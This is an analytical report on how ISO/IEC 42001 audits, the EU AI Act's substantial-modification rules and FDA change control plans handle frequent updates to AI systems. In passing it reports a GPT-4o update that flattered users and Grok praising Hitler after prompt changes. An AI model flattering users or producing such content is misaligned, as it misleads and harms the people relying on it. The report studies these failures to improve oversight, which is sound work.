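The certification body may not advise its clients on AI management or recommend specific solutions. Before the audit, it must ask whether the client will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. The auditors may audit the client without seeing this material if they think they can do their job without it. Otherwise, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access.

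Some large developers obtained certificates before ISO had published its special rules for AI auditors. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 that covered four of its services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several companies. Anthropic announced one for its AI management system in January 2025. In August 2025, server faults degraded Claude's answers. A company can have a working system for managing AI and still suffer a fault that its tests miss, so these faults do not prove that the audit was bad. But they do show that the certificate did not guarantee customers steady quality.

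### Twenty-six versions between two audits

A provider that rents out customer-service assistants and ships an update every two weeks would release about 26 versions between annual audits.

The certification body will probably not hear about most changes to the AI system between audits. A certified client must report, without delay, matters that may affect its management system's ability to keep meeting the standard. The examples in NABCB's checklist are changes in ownership, key managers or technical staff, addresses and sites, the scope of operations, and major changes to the management system. Replacing a model would not usually fall under any of these, so the provider could do it without telling the certification body.

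Surveillance audits are short. The consultancy Elevate Consult puts the on-site part of the main audit at two to five days and a surveillance audit at 30 to 50% of that, or between about half a day and two and a half days. These figures are only a rough guide, because ISO/IEC 42006 has its own method for calculating audit time. Even the longest visit, at eight hours a day, would allow only 46 minutes per version if the auditor did nothing else, and the auditor also has to cover complaints, internal audits and several other subjects.

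The auditor will therefore ask for the list of changes and choose a few, say five. For each one, she can find out who proposed the change, how the provider classified it, which tests the provider ran, who approved the release and what monitoring showed afterwards, and compare this with the provider's written procedure. If an engineer skipped a required test on one of the 26 updates, a random sample of five has a 19% chance of including that update. If engineers skipped the test on three updates, the chance of including at least one rises to 49%.

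A good auditor would look first at the updates that seem most risky rather than choose at random. This helps if the provider classified the updates well, but less so with an update that everyone thought was minor, which is how OpenAI seems to have seen the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. She might also notice if the provider had classified all 26 updates as insignificant, including two changes of model, and would then have good reason to ask how it applies its criteria.

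The assistant may behave badly even if the file is complete. Version 14 might have passed every test in the procedure and then spent two weeks telling customers that they could not return faulty goods, because none of the tests covered returns. By the time of the audit, the provider would have replaced it twelve times. The auditor could not try version 14, and her job would not require her to. She could still find the problem in the complaints file, then check whether the provider had looked for the cause and added a test. An annual audit can therefore establish fairly well whether a company learns from the failures it knows about.

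Between visits, certification bodies may also carry out short-notice audits to investigate complaints or respond to changes, and they must suspend a certificate if the management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements. When a provider releases updates every fortnight, such action depends on somebody outside the provider noticing a problem and knowing whom to tell.

### The clauses applied to GPT-4o and Grok

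The flattering version of GPT-4o was a planned change, so clause 8.1 would have required OpenAI to control it. OpenAI followed its release process, which included several kinds of test, so an auditor would probably have found that it conformed.

More would have depended on whether OpenAI considered the update significant, which the standard would have left it to decide. OpenAI expected few people to notice the change, so it might have decided that the update was not significant, though that would have been hard to defend for such a widely used product. If it had called the update significant, it would have had to repeat the risk and impact assessments. The standard would have required the assessors to consider how the new model might affect the individuals who talk to it. They could have raised the effect on people who rely on it for personal advice, but they could also have missed it, and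 the standard contains no test for sycophancy.

The control on reporting concerns might have given the uneasy testers a formal way to object. But it would not have helped OpenAI decide how to weigh a tester's impression against a good A/B result, which is what OpenAI got wrong.

The standard fits the Grok incident of May 2025 much better. Somebody bypassed xAI's review process and altered the live prompt. Not following an established procedure is a clear nonconformity, and xAI would have had to find the cause and remove it. Event logs should have shown who made the change. An auditor would also have asked about the similar edit in February, since a second unauthorised change within a few months is good evidence that the corrective action after the first had not worked.

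In July, an update brought old instructions back into use and Grok began praising Hitler. xAI had intended the update but not this effect, so clause 8.1 would have required it to review what had happened and limit the harm. Taking the bot offline would count as limiting the harm. It is less clear whether the standard would have required xAI to catch the problem before release. Its controls call for verification and validation, but xAI would have decided what to verify. It could have conformed by testing the reply bot on ordinary questions and recording good results, without ever testing it on a thread full of hate speech.

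The standard would have done least about xAI's deliberate shifts in Grok's political answers, because the company's leaders wanted them and the standard lets an organisation set its own AI objectives. If xAI had adopted an AI policy that promised political neutrality, an auditor could have held it to that policy. Otherwise xAI would only have had to control the edits and, if it considered them significant, assess their effects on society before releasing them.

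In these cases, the clauses are most effective when a company breaks its own rules and least effective when it follows rules that are too weak. This is to be expected, since the standard leaves each organisation to write most of the rules.

### What the certificate proves

Defenders of the standard can reply that this flexibility is its main strength. If the drafters had listed required behaviours in 2023, they would have written tests for that year's chatbots and probably left out sycophancy, as OpenAI itself did two years later. A list of fixed tests would have been out of date within months, and developers would have trained their models to pass it. Standards bodies also revise slowly. ISO, for example, took eleven years to replace the 2015 edition of ISO 9001. A requirement to assess, monitor and correct applies just as well to products the drafters had not imagined.

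Another argument for certifying the organisation is that, under any workable scheme, somebody inside the company has to judge most changes. It therefore helps to know whether the company has assigned people to that task, and whether they keep records and investigate failures. A certificate provides some evidence of this from an outsider who is barred from selling the company advice. ISO/IEC 42006 also limits what a certificate can claim, by requiring each one to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

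The critics answer that buyers want to know whether the product is safe, and that the certificate does not address this. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) make this point about AI that controls physical machines in *CEDAR-42001*, using the example of a robotaxi run by Cruise. In October 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over as programmed while the pedestrian was still underneath it. An auditor who had read Cruise's procedures beforehand might have found a properly approved design for pulling over after a collision.

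Surve and colleagues turned the standard's clauses into 159 audit questions and applied them to an invented operator of autonomous vehicles to show the gap between conformity and assurance. They found that 89.9% of the answers conformed. They then scored each practice from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including whether staff carried it out consistently and whether anyone monitored it. Only 34.3% of the conforming answers met their definition of high assurance. With other reasonable definitions, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%.

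These percentages are little evidence about real companies, because the researchers invented both the operator's evidence and the scoring scheme. The exercise does show that the two judgements can differ, since a company can satisfy a clause with a practice that exists, has an owner and leaves records but is too weak for the danger involved.

The standard adds to this worry by defining effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. Auditors must determine whether the management system is effective, so a company with modest plans can do well. They must also check that the company has identified the controls its risks call for, which limits how modest the plans can be, although the company also writes the risk assessment.

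Certification does not replace legal compliance, but lawmakers have sometimes given the standard legal weight. Dhiman recounts that Colorado's original AI Act recognised it, along with NIST's framework, as a basis for a defence against liability. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

Whether certification leads to fewer failures is hard to test. AI Standards Hub reports that many organisations adopting the standard were at an early stage and planned to introduce controls later. Those that already followed the standards for quality and information security suggested that they could update their existing controls at limited cost. These findings help estimate the cost of adoption, but they don't show whether the organisations' AI systems improved. A proper test would compare how often certified and uncertified companies release harmful updates and how quickly they catch them. It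 would also have to account for the fact that careful companies are probably more likely to seek certification.

On balance, the defence seems right about what such a standard can do, and the critics seem right about what buyers are likely to read into it. The most serious weakness is the word "significant". A company can set a high threshold for reassessment, apply it faithfully for three years and keep its certificate without its customers ever learning what the threshold is. On request, a certification body must disclose a client's name, location, scope and certificate status, and the standard it certified against. It treats almost everything else as confidential unless the client has made it public. The certificate gives the version of the statement of applicability, but that does not show which changes the company reassesses. A retailer choosing between two certified suppliers would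 have to ask each which changes lead to a new impact assessment and when it last carried one out.

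## The EU AI Act: when a changed system counts as new

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves each organisation to decide which changes are significant, but the EU AI Act defines when a changed high-risk system counts as a new one. The Act then requires the system to be assessed again, and a customer who made the change may take over the provider's legal duties.

These rules do not bind anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and education, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. The amendments did not change the definition.

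### The definition, part by part

The Act calls this threshold "substantial modification". *Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines it as a change to an AI system after the system is supplied that is "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

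A substantial modification requires a change to the AI system, which the Act defines as a machine-based system. Drift caused by new kinds of applicants or patients therefore does not count, however far accuracy falls. In CERRE's hospital example, neither the pre-declared recalibration of the risk scores nor its effect on the ward system counts, even though the ward system might now miss a deteriorating patient. Cuts to human oversight are harder to classify. The Act requires human oversight, so halving the number of reviewers could affect compliance, but it is doubtful that a staffing decision changes a machine-based system. CERRE suggests that official guidance should cover such organisational changes.

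The change must also come after the provider has placed the system on the market or put it into service. Supplying a system for free counts, as does a company's first use of a tool it built for itself. A/B tests are hard to classify. Suppose a vendor routes one in twenty job applications to a new version of its recruitment tool. CERRE notes that this could be either research on the new version or deployment of a modified system. The Act allows providers to test high-risk systems on real people if they meet conditions such as a testing plan and informed consent, but only before the system reaches the market. An update to a tool already on sale seems to qualify only if it makes the tool a new system. The vendor would therefore have to decide whether the update is substantial before running the test that would show its effects.

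Much of the uncertainty comes from the words "foreseen or planned". Read literally, the definition of a substantial modification excludes any change the provider foresaw in the initial assessment, whatever its effect. The provider must still monitor the system in use and correct it where necessary, so a bad result is not lawful just because the change was foreseen. Under this reading, however, the change does not require a new assessment, which might have caught the problem before release.

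It is also unclear how much a change must affect compliance to count as substantial. Article 3 requires that compliance "is affected". *Recital 128*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, sets a lower threshold, a change that "may affect" compliance. A recital can help courts interpret an article but cannot override it. A more sensible reading of Article 3 is that compliance is affected when the evidence from the first assessment no longer shows that the system complies. The article can hardly require that the system has stopped complying, because the provider could not lawfully keep supplying such a system anyway. On the more sensible reading, an update that raises a recruitment tool's overall accuracy from 88% to 91% could still be substantial if the vendor no longer knows how the tool treats applicants over fifty.

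The recital's examples are a change of operating system or software architecture. These fit conventional software better than language models. A language model may behave the same on a new operating system, while adding one sentence to its prompt may change its behavior a great deal.

The other trigger is a change of intended purpose. Under the Act, the purpose depends on what the provider writes, including the instructions for use, technical documentation and promotional material. If a vendor assessed its tool for ranking applicants for shop jobs and then advertises it for choosing managers, it has arguably given the tool a new purpose. It is uncertain whether the advertisement alone would be enough, because the definition requires a change to the system that results in the new purpose.

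### A test from product law

Recital 128 refers to a "commonly established notion" of substantial modification in EU product law. CERRE traces this notion to the 2022 Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to EU product rules, which sets three conditions for treating a modified product as new. First, the modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee. Second, the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. Third, someone supplies the modified product or, where relevant, puts it into service. A workshop that fits old kettles with a more powerful heating element and sells them would probably meet all three conditions.

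The AI Act differs from this test in two ways. It does not require the risk to have increased, so a change that makes a system safer overall can still be substantial. Article 43 also requires a new assessment even if the current deployer keeps using the modified system and nobody supplies it to anyone else.

The Blue Guide also limits how much work a manufacturer has to repeat. Existing tests and documents remain valid for aspects the change does not affect, and software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. The guide is not binding, and Article 43 contains no such rule. If the same approach applies under the AI Act, a vendor that replaced the model in its recruitment tool would have to test accuracy and bias again but could keep much of its documentation.

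The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital parts, defines "substantial modification" in almost the same way as the AI Act, and the Commission has drafted guidance on applying the definition to software updates. As CERRE describes the draft, the main question is whether an update introduces new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Manufacturers should consider, for example, whether the update enables new kinds of attack or makes a known risk more likely. The draft includes worked examples of updates that count as substantial modifications and updates that do not. CERRE recommends copying the method but not the thresholds, which seems right because the risks of AI systems can be harder to identify from the design. An engineer can often see from the design that an update opens a new network connection, but she usually has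 to test a recruitment tool to find out whether an update makes it less fair to older applicants.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, puts a definition similar to the Blue Guide's into binding law. This definition will matter for AI because the European Parliament and Council removed machinery from most of the AI Act in 2026. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation's definition will therefore govern changes to, for example, the AI that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close.

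The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products supplied after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it can be liable as its manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, the Directive uses that threshold, so the AI Act's definition could also help determine who must compensate someone injured by a modified system.

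### Who has to assess the system again

For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The vendor of a recruitment tool therefore decides whether its own update is substantial and, if so, assesses the updated tool. A national market surveillance authority can disagree later, but the vendor does not need approval before release. The Act allows the Commission to require outside assessment for these uses, taking into account how well self-assessment has worked.

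Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need a certificate from a notified body, an outside assessor designated for this work, if they have not fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires certified providers to report any planned change that "could affect" compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. It also carries out periodic audits, during which it may test the system itself.

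This is considerably better than letting providers judge their own updates, and the supplement is a useful compromise between a full assessment and none. One weakness is that the provider still decides which changes could affect compliance, and therefore which ones to report.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after supply. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider pre-determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed them at that time.

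The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A tool that adjusts its rankings after every hiring decision would fit this description, but one that engineers retrain each spring and release as a new version probably would not. The provider of the retrained tool would have to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the general definition, which have fewer conditions attached. Fewer conditions make sense here because engineers can test a retrained model before releasing it, while a system that adapts by itself may change before anyone has checked it. How precisely the provider has to describe either kind of change is a matter for the technical standards, chiefly EN 18286.

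### When the customer becomes the provider

Article 25 of the AI Act transfers the provider's duties to a customer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system, if the system remains high-risk afterwards. The duties also pass to anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose. CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruitment tool on it. The tool sends the chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company has not altered the model, but it has become the provider of a high-risk system. Cases in which staff or AI agents gradually start using the chat system in such ways are harder, because no earlier assessment defined its purpose.

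The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. They also made breaching this duty an offence that can lead to fines. An original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption makes sense for a chat system, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a recruitment tool that was high-risk from the start.

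All this assumes that the companies involved know the system has been modified. CERRE finds no direct duty on a customer to tell the original provider about a modification, and a company that sells access to its system through a programming interface may be unable to monitor all its customers. A retailer could also cross the threshold without realising it. The vendor and the retailer would then both believe that the retailer was using an assessed system, and neither would assess it again.

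### Systems supplied before the duties start

Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems supplied before the relevant starting date unless, from that date, they undergo "significant changes in their designs". A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay on sale without a conformity assessment until its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if their designs have not changed.

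The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that the exemption applies to a "type and model", so a provider that has lawfully supplied one unit before the date may go on supplying others of the same design. This suits equipment manufactured in identical copies better than hosted software, because a software vendor may run a single copy for all its customers and update it every two weeks. The recital is also inconsistent about how much change ends the exemption. It first makes the exemption last as long as the design "remains unchanged", then provides that a "significant change" ends it.

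Recital 177 of the AI Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but two difficulties remain. First, the recital mentions changes in "design or intended purpose", whereas the article mentions only designs, so a vendor might argue that it can sell an old tool for a new purpose without losing the exemption. Second, a substantial modification is a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee, but a recruitment tool from before the starting date will usually have had no such assessment. An authority would have to compare the changed tool with whatever records the vendor kept.

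Vendors therefore have a reason to release products before December 2027 and to describe later updates as insignificant. If a vendor honestly assesses whether its updates are significant, the exemption should not last long for a product that changes often. But a vendor could prolong the exemption by leaving an old model in place, and would save money by not fixing its weaknesses.

### The recruitment tool, change by change

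CERRE considers possible changes to a recruitment tool that a retailer buys from a vendor. The vendor has assessed the tool for ranking applicants against a set profile for entry-level shop jobs. CERRE leaves most of the cases open because much depends on what the vendor wrote in the first assessment.

Suppose the retailer starts using the tool for all its vacancies, including those for accountants and store managers. It has added no functions or data, so the question is whether the intended purpose has changed. The Act includes the specific context of use in that purpose, and the vendor assessed the tool for entry-level jobs, which suggests that it has. However, the tool is still used for recruitment, the same Annex III use, and CERRE considers the threshold unclear when a purpose expands within one listed use. It is also debatable whether using a tool more widely changes the AI system at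 all, although it might if the retailer has to enter new job profiles.

Routine retraining on recent applications does not change the tool's purpose, so whether the retrained tool counts as new depends on whether the vendor foresaw the retraining and whether any resulting shift between demographic groups affects compliance. If the vendor's assessment provided for annual retraining and required the shortlisting rates of men and women to stay within four percentage points of each other, a six-point gap would fall outside the plan. If the assessment mentioned only that customers may retrain the tool, the definition does not settle whether the vendor foresaw the six-point gap or just the retraining.

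The personnel department might instead adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. The vendor provides these settings, so it presumably foresaw that customers would use them. If it also tested the range they allow, the change is probably not substantial. This is less clear if the department uses a combination of permitted settings that the vendor never tested. A lower cut-off also puts more people on the shortlist, which leaves the retailer's staff less time to check each one.

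Swapping the underlying model is more serious because, in CERRE's example, it significantly affects the tool's accuracy, which is one of the Act's requirements. The vendor's best argument would be that it had foreseen the swap. A plan to adopt newer versions only if they passed a fixed set of tests would support that argument much better than a sentence reserving the right to upgrade.

The model's supplier could also change the model without the vendor's knowledge. This would still count as a change to the recruitment tool, since the definition does not depend on who makes the change. Read literally, Article 25 might even make the supplier the provider of the recruitment tool, as a third party that made a substantial modification. It seems more natural for the vendor to remain responsible and protect itself by contract. The Act already requires a written agreement between the provider of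 a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model, and the vendor could use that agreement to require notice of updates.

Using the tool to choose employees for promotion is the clearest case of a substantial change. Annex III lists promotion as a separate use, and CERRE argues that authorities can presume a shift from one listed use to another is substantial. The retailer has also fed the tool performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never validated it to process. Unless the vendor's assessment covered the new use and data, the retailer becomes the provider.

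Finally, the retailer adds a feature that analyses applicants' video recordings and recommends who would suit the job. The tool still assesses applicants, so its purpose arguably stays the same, but the change could affect compliance because the first assessment contains no evidence about video. For example, nobody knows how the feature treats applicants with a stammer. This change is very probably substantial. If the feature inferred applicants' emotions from their faces or voices, a new assessment would not make it lawful, because the Act bans most emotion recognition in the workplace.

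### Staying below the threshold

A vendor gains from describing future changes broadly in the first assessment, since it doesn't have to repeat the assessment for changes it foresaw. The law should encourage this up to a point, because a vendor that wants to cover every kind of job has to test its tool on every kind of job, at its own expense and before any applicant depends on the result. The danger is that a vendor will describe changes broadly without testing for them. A sentence such as "the provider may update the model to maintain performance" would cover almost any change and take little effort to write. Since the vendor carries out the assessment itself, it's possible that nobody outside the company would read that sentence before the tool went on sale.

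The vendor may have the opposite interest when customers make the changes. If the vendor does not foresee in its assessment that a retailer will retrain the tool, a retailer that retrains it may become the provider, and the vendor would then no longer have most of its duties for that system. A vendor could therefore describe its own future changes broadly and its customers' changes narrowly.

A firm can also choose a technique that looks less like a modification. If it wants its recruitment tool to favour applicants who have worked night shifts, it can fine-tune the model on past hiring decisions or add a sentence to the prompt. The definition does not distinguish between the two, and CERRE lists both among the changes that can alter a system's risks. But fine-tuning produces a new model, a training dataset and a computing bill, which an inspector can recognise as signs of a modification.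 An edited prompt is easier to pass off as a change of settings. The EU's separate rule for modified general-purpose models adds to the incentive to edit the prompt, because that rule depends on the computing power used for the modification, and writing a prompt uses no training compute.

It is unclear how many firms choose prompts over fine-tuning in order to avoid a new assessment. The preference could do harm because prompts can have large effects. xAI, for example, traced Grok's praise of Hitler to a few passages of instructions. The preference could also lead to worse products. Suppose a vendor discovers that its tool underrates applicants with foreign degrees. Fine-tuning on corrected examples might fix the problem more reliably than an instruction to be fair, but a vendor that wanted to avoid the assessment would be tempted to write the instruction.

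Some providers may try to avoid the high-risk rules. The Act lets a provider classify an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a preparatory task. The rule on substantial modifications to high-risk systems then does not apply, though an authority can overturn the classification. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's summary, warns that this exception could be narrower than many providers expect.

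### Guidelines and the dispute over routine updates

*Article 96* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to develop guidelines on substantial modification, which could resolve many of these doubts. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published even a draft. The guidelines are on its list of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but the Act sets no deadline for them. Other guidelines are further along. The Commission approved draft guidelines on transparency on 20 July (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026), and the draft on high-risk classification was open for comment until 23 July.

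CERRE proposes that the guidelines set out criteria for deciding when a change affects compliance, with lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial. The criteria would include new functions that create new or greater risks, and significant effects on performance, bias or robustness. CERRE also wants the definition to generally exclude routine changes.

The case for this is strong in some respects. Companies update AI systems constantly, and many updates make them better. If every fortnightly release required a new assessment, a vendor might batch its corrections and leave a tool with a known bias in use for months. Providers also have to monitor their systems after supplying them, whether or not an update is substantial. Some of CERRE's members have an interest in lighter rules, but that does not make these arguments wrong.

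The main objection is that a routine update can have a large effect, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did. Monitoring caught that problem within days because millions of people were talking to the model and could see its answers. But a job applicant rejected by an updated recruitment system does not know how the previous version would have ranked her, so she has no reason to complain about the update. Small changes can also add up, and CERRE itself suggests that the Commission consider periodic reassessments to deal with this.

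Industry's argument is also weaker if the Blue Guide's limit on repeated tests applies to AI, because a new assessment would then cost less. The best solution is probably to exempt an update only if the provider has set limits in advance and tested the new version against them before release. A vendor that retrains its tool every year would then be exempt if it had set a limit on the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates and the new version stayed within it. If the vendor had only written that it might retrain the tool, it would have to assess it again.

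## US medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices release certain updates without a new review if they set limits for those updates in advance and test each new version against them. The AI Act's exception for pre-determined changes is based on a similar idea, but the FDA reads the limits before the device goes on sale and can reject them.

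### Why updates needed a new submission

A manufacturer usually needs the FDA's authorisation before it can sell a device, and there are three main routes. Under the 510(k) route, it shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, the "predicate". High-risk devices go through premarket approval, a fuller review. The De Novo route is for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate.

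The authorisation covers the device as submitted. After a 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer must file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, where the manufacturer must file again before making any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions.

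This works well enough for an infusion pump redesigned every few years. But retraining a model can affect safety as much as redesigning a pump, and a manufacturer may want to retrain every few months. A new submission can take months, according to the industry guide MedDeviceGuide, and patients get the older model in the meantime. Manufacturers therefore had a reason not to retrain a model even when they had better data for it.

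In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed reviewing future changes to a device together with the device itself. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency accepted some plans for such changes before it had explicit legal authority to do so. Congress granted that authority in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under 515C, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may attach conditions to the plan, such as performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended.

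The FDA explained what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance it issued in December 2024. The current version dates from August 2025 (FDA, 2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises what it covers, including the contents of a plan, the duties that come with it and the changes that still need a new submission. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA's separate guidance on plans for devices in general was still a draft in May 2026. An international forum of device regulators finalised its own principles for change plans in August 2026, so other countries may adopt similar schemes.

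### The three parts of a plan

A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each change the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends keeping the list short and including only changes that are specific and testable. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same type, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make changes, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every copy of the device will get them. Two hospitals may therefore have different versions of the same product. The FDA will also consider plans for devices that update themselves, though it suggests that manufacturers limit how much these devices can change.

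The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers four subjects:

- **Data.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect new data and who will decide the correct answer for each case. It must keep the test data away from the developers, and these data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data.
- **Retraining.** It identifies which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining, for example a certain amount of new data or observed drift.
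- **Performance evaluation.** It fixes the measurements, the statistical tests and the results that count as a pass. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version.
- **Updates.** It describes how it will install the new version, inform users and monitor performance. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for going back to an earlier version.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the original device with a version containing each planned change and weighs the benefits and risks, including bias. It then has to consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Suppose one planned change makes an alarm less sensitive to brief spikes in a patient's pulse, and another lets the device work with a cheaper sensor that smooths out its readings. Each may be harmless alone, but together they could delay the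 alarm for a patient who is deteriorating.

A reviewer would be unlikely to accept a sentence that only reserves the right to update the model, because it specifies no change and no test. If the manufacturer cannot fix a weak plan, the FDA may authorise the device on condition that the manufacturer withdraws the plan. The device can then go on sale, but later significant changes need their own submissions.

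### A patient monitor with illustrative numbers

One hypothetical example in the guidance is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes it detects, close to the original device's.

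The FDA uses letters in place of figures, so the numbers here are invented. In this example, the original device detects 90% of episodes, and the plan allows a loss of no more than three percentage points. The manufacturer must show, with the usual 95% confidence, that the new version's sensitivity is above 87%. For simplicity, the calculation treats the original 90% as exactly known. The manufacturer trains three candidates, all of which give significantly fewer false alarms.

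| Candidate | Unstable episodes in the test | Measured sensitivity | Lower end of 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 89.5% | 87.6% | May ship |
| B | 1,000 | 88.5% | 86.5% | Blocked |
| C | 200 | 89.5% | 85.3% | Blocked |

Candidate B's measured loss is 1.5 points, but the test cannot rule out a true loss of more than three points. Candidate C did exactly as well as A, but its test was too small. If A also meets the plan's other criteria, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA, once it has updated the labelling and told users.

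For B and C, the manufacturer has to record the failure and keep the old version in use. It may repeat the test if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This restriction matters because a manufacturer that keeps trying will eventually pass by chance. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 87% has about a 2.5% chance of passing any one test. If the manufacturer tested ten such versions, each on fresh data, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one would pass. Reusing the same test data is a different problem, because developers gradually learn what is in it. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this, and limiting the number of attempts would be a sensible part of the answer.

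The limit stays at 87% for the fifth update and the tenth, because the margin is relative to the original device. The manufacturer therefore can't keep letting performance fall by a point with each update, as the retailer did with its refund assistant. Under Section 515C, a company that claims its later device is equivalent to the monitor must likewise compare it with the version from before any changes under the plan. A modified version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

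In another version of the example, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. Sensitivity and false alarms are the same as before. If the manufacturer wants to advertise the prediction, it needs a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing it. The improvement still needs review because a nurse who gets an early warning about a patient who looks stable has to decide whether to intervene, and nobody has yet checked whether such warnings lead to better decisions.

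A change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer made it. In the FDA's example of software that recommends ventilator settings, the plan covers retraining for patients with a particular condition. The manufacturer does the retraining but has to define the correct answers differently from the protocol, so it needs a new submission. Releasing the update without one would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded". The FDA could then seek a seizure or an injunction, whereas a company that breaks its own rules under ISO/IEC 42001 risks losing its certificate.

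Even an update that passes every test can cause update opacity. Nurses used to false alarms, for example, may keep responding slowly after the alarm has become more reliable. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a second threshold, lower than the one that reopens the assessment. If a change crossed it, the manufacturer would have to tell the people who rely on the device. The FDA's recommendation to inform users about changes in performance partly does this, but a release note may not reach the nurses who respond to the alarm.

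### The plan inside the quality system

Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer decides whether each change fits it and records that decision in its own files. The FDA does not approve individual updates. If the manufacturer later files a submission for something else, it should summarise the changes it has made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again.

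The scheme therefore relies heavily on the manufacturer's quality system. The FDA's revised rules on these systems took effect on 2 February 2026, replacing most of the agency's own text with the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for medical devices. The FDA considers its earlier requirements and the standard's substantially similar, so the revision probably did more to align American and foreign paperwork than to change how manufacturers handle updates.

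The FDA can reject a manufacturer's plan because of a poor quality system. Under premarket approval, it must refuse a plan if it finds that the manufacturing methods or controls do not conform to the quality rules. Under the 510(k) route, it may withhold clearance only if the failure to conform is substantially likely to present a serious risk to health.

ISO 13485 is a management system standard and, like ISO/IEC 42001, does not itself set performance limits, such as a requirement that the monitor's sensitivity stay above 87%. The plan sets that limit, and the quality system should ensure that somebody runs the test, records the result and stops a release that fails. An inspector can then compare the manufacturer's records with a limit that the FDA agreed to, whereas an auditor under ISO/IEC 42001 usually has only the company's own threshold. Combining the plan with the quality system seems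 to be the scheme's main strength. The scheme is also expensive, because a manufacturer has to design tests for changes it may never make and the FDA has to employ people who can judge them.

### How much manufacturers use plans

The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, up from fewer than 100 in 2018, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Most of these devices do not appear to have a change plan. IntuitionLabs, in a vendor's guide that relies on expert opinion, describes most AI devices as still "locked" and estimates that only a small fraction have plans. That is weak evidence for a precise figure, but a low share would make sense, because a manufacturer that retrains its model every three years may find one ordinary submission cheaper than a plan, and a small company may not know what it will want to change.

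The FDA authorised Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, together with a plan for updating it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that the manufacturer made under that plan. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the device correctly clears). The developers split the data so that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. They also checked that the new version was not appreciably worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

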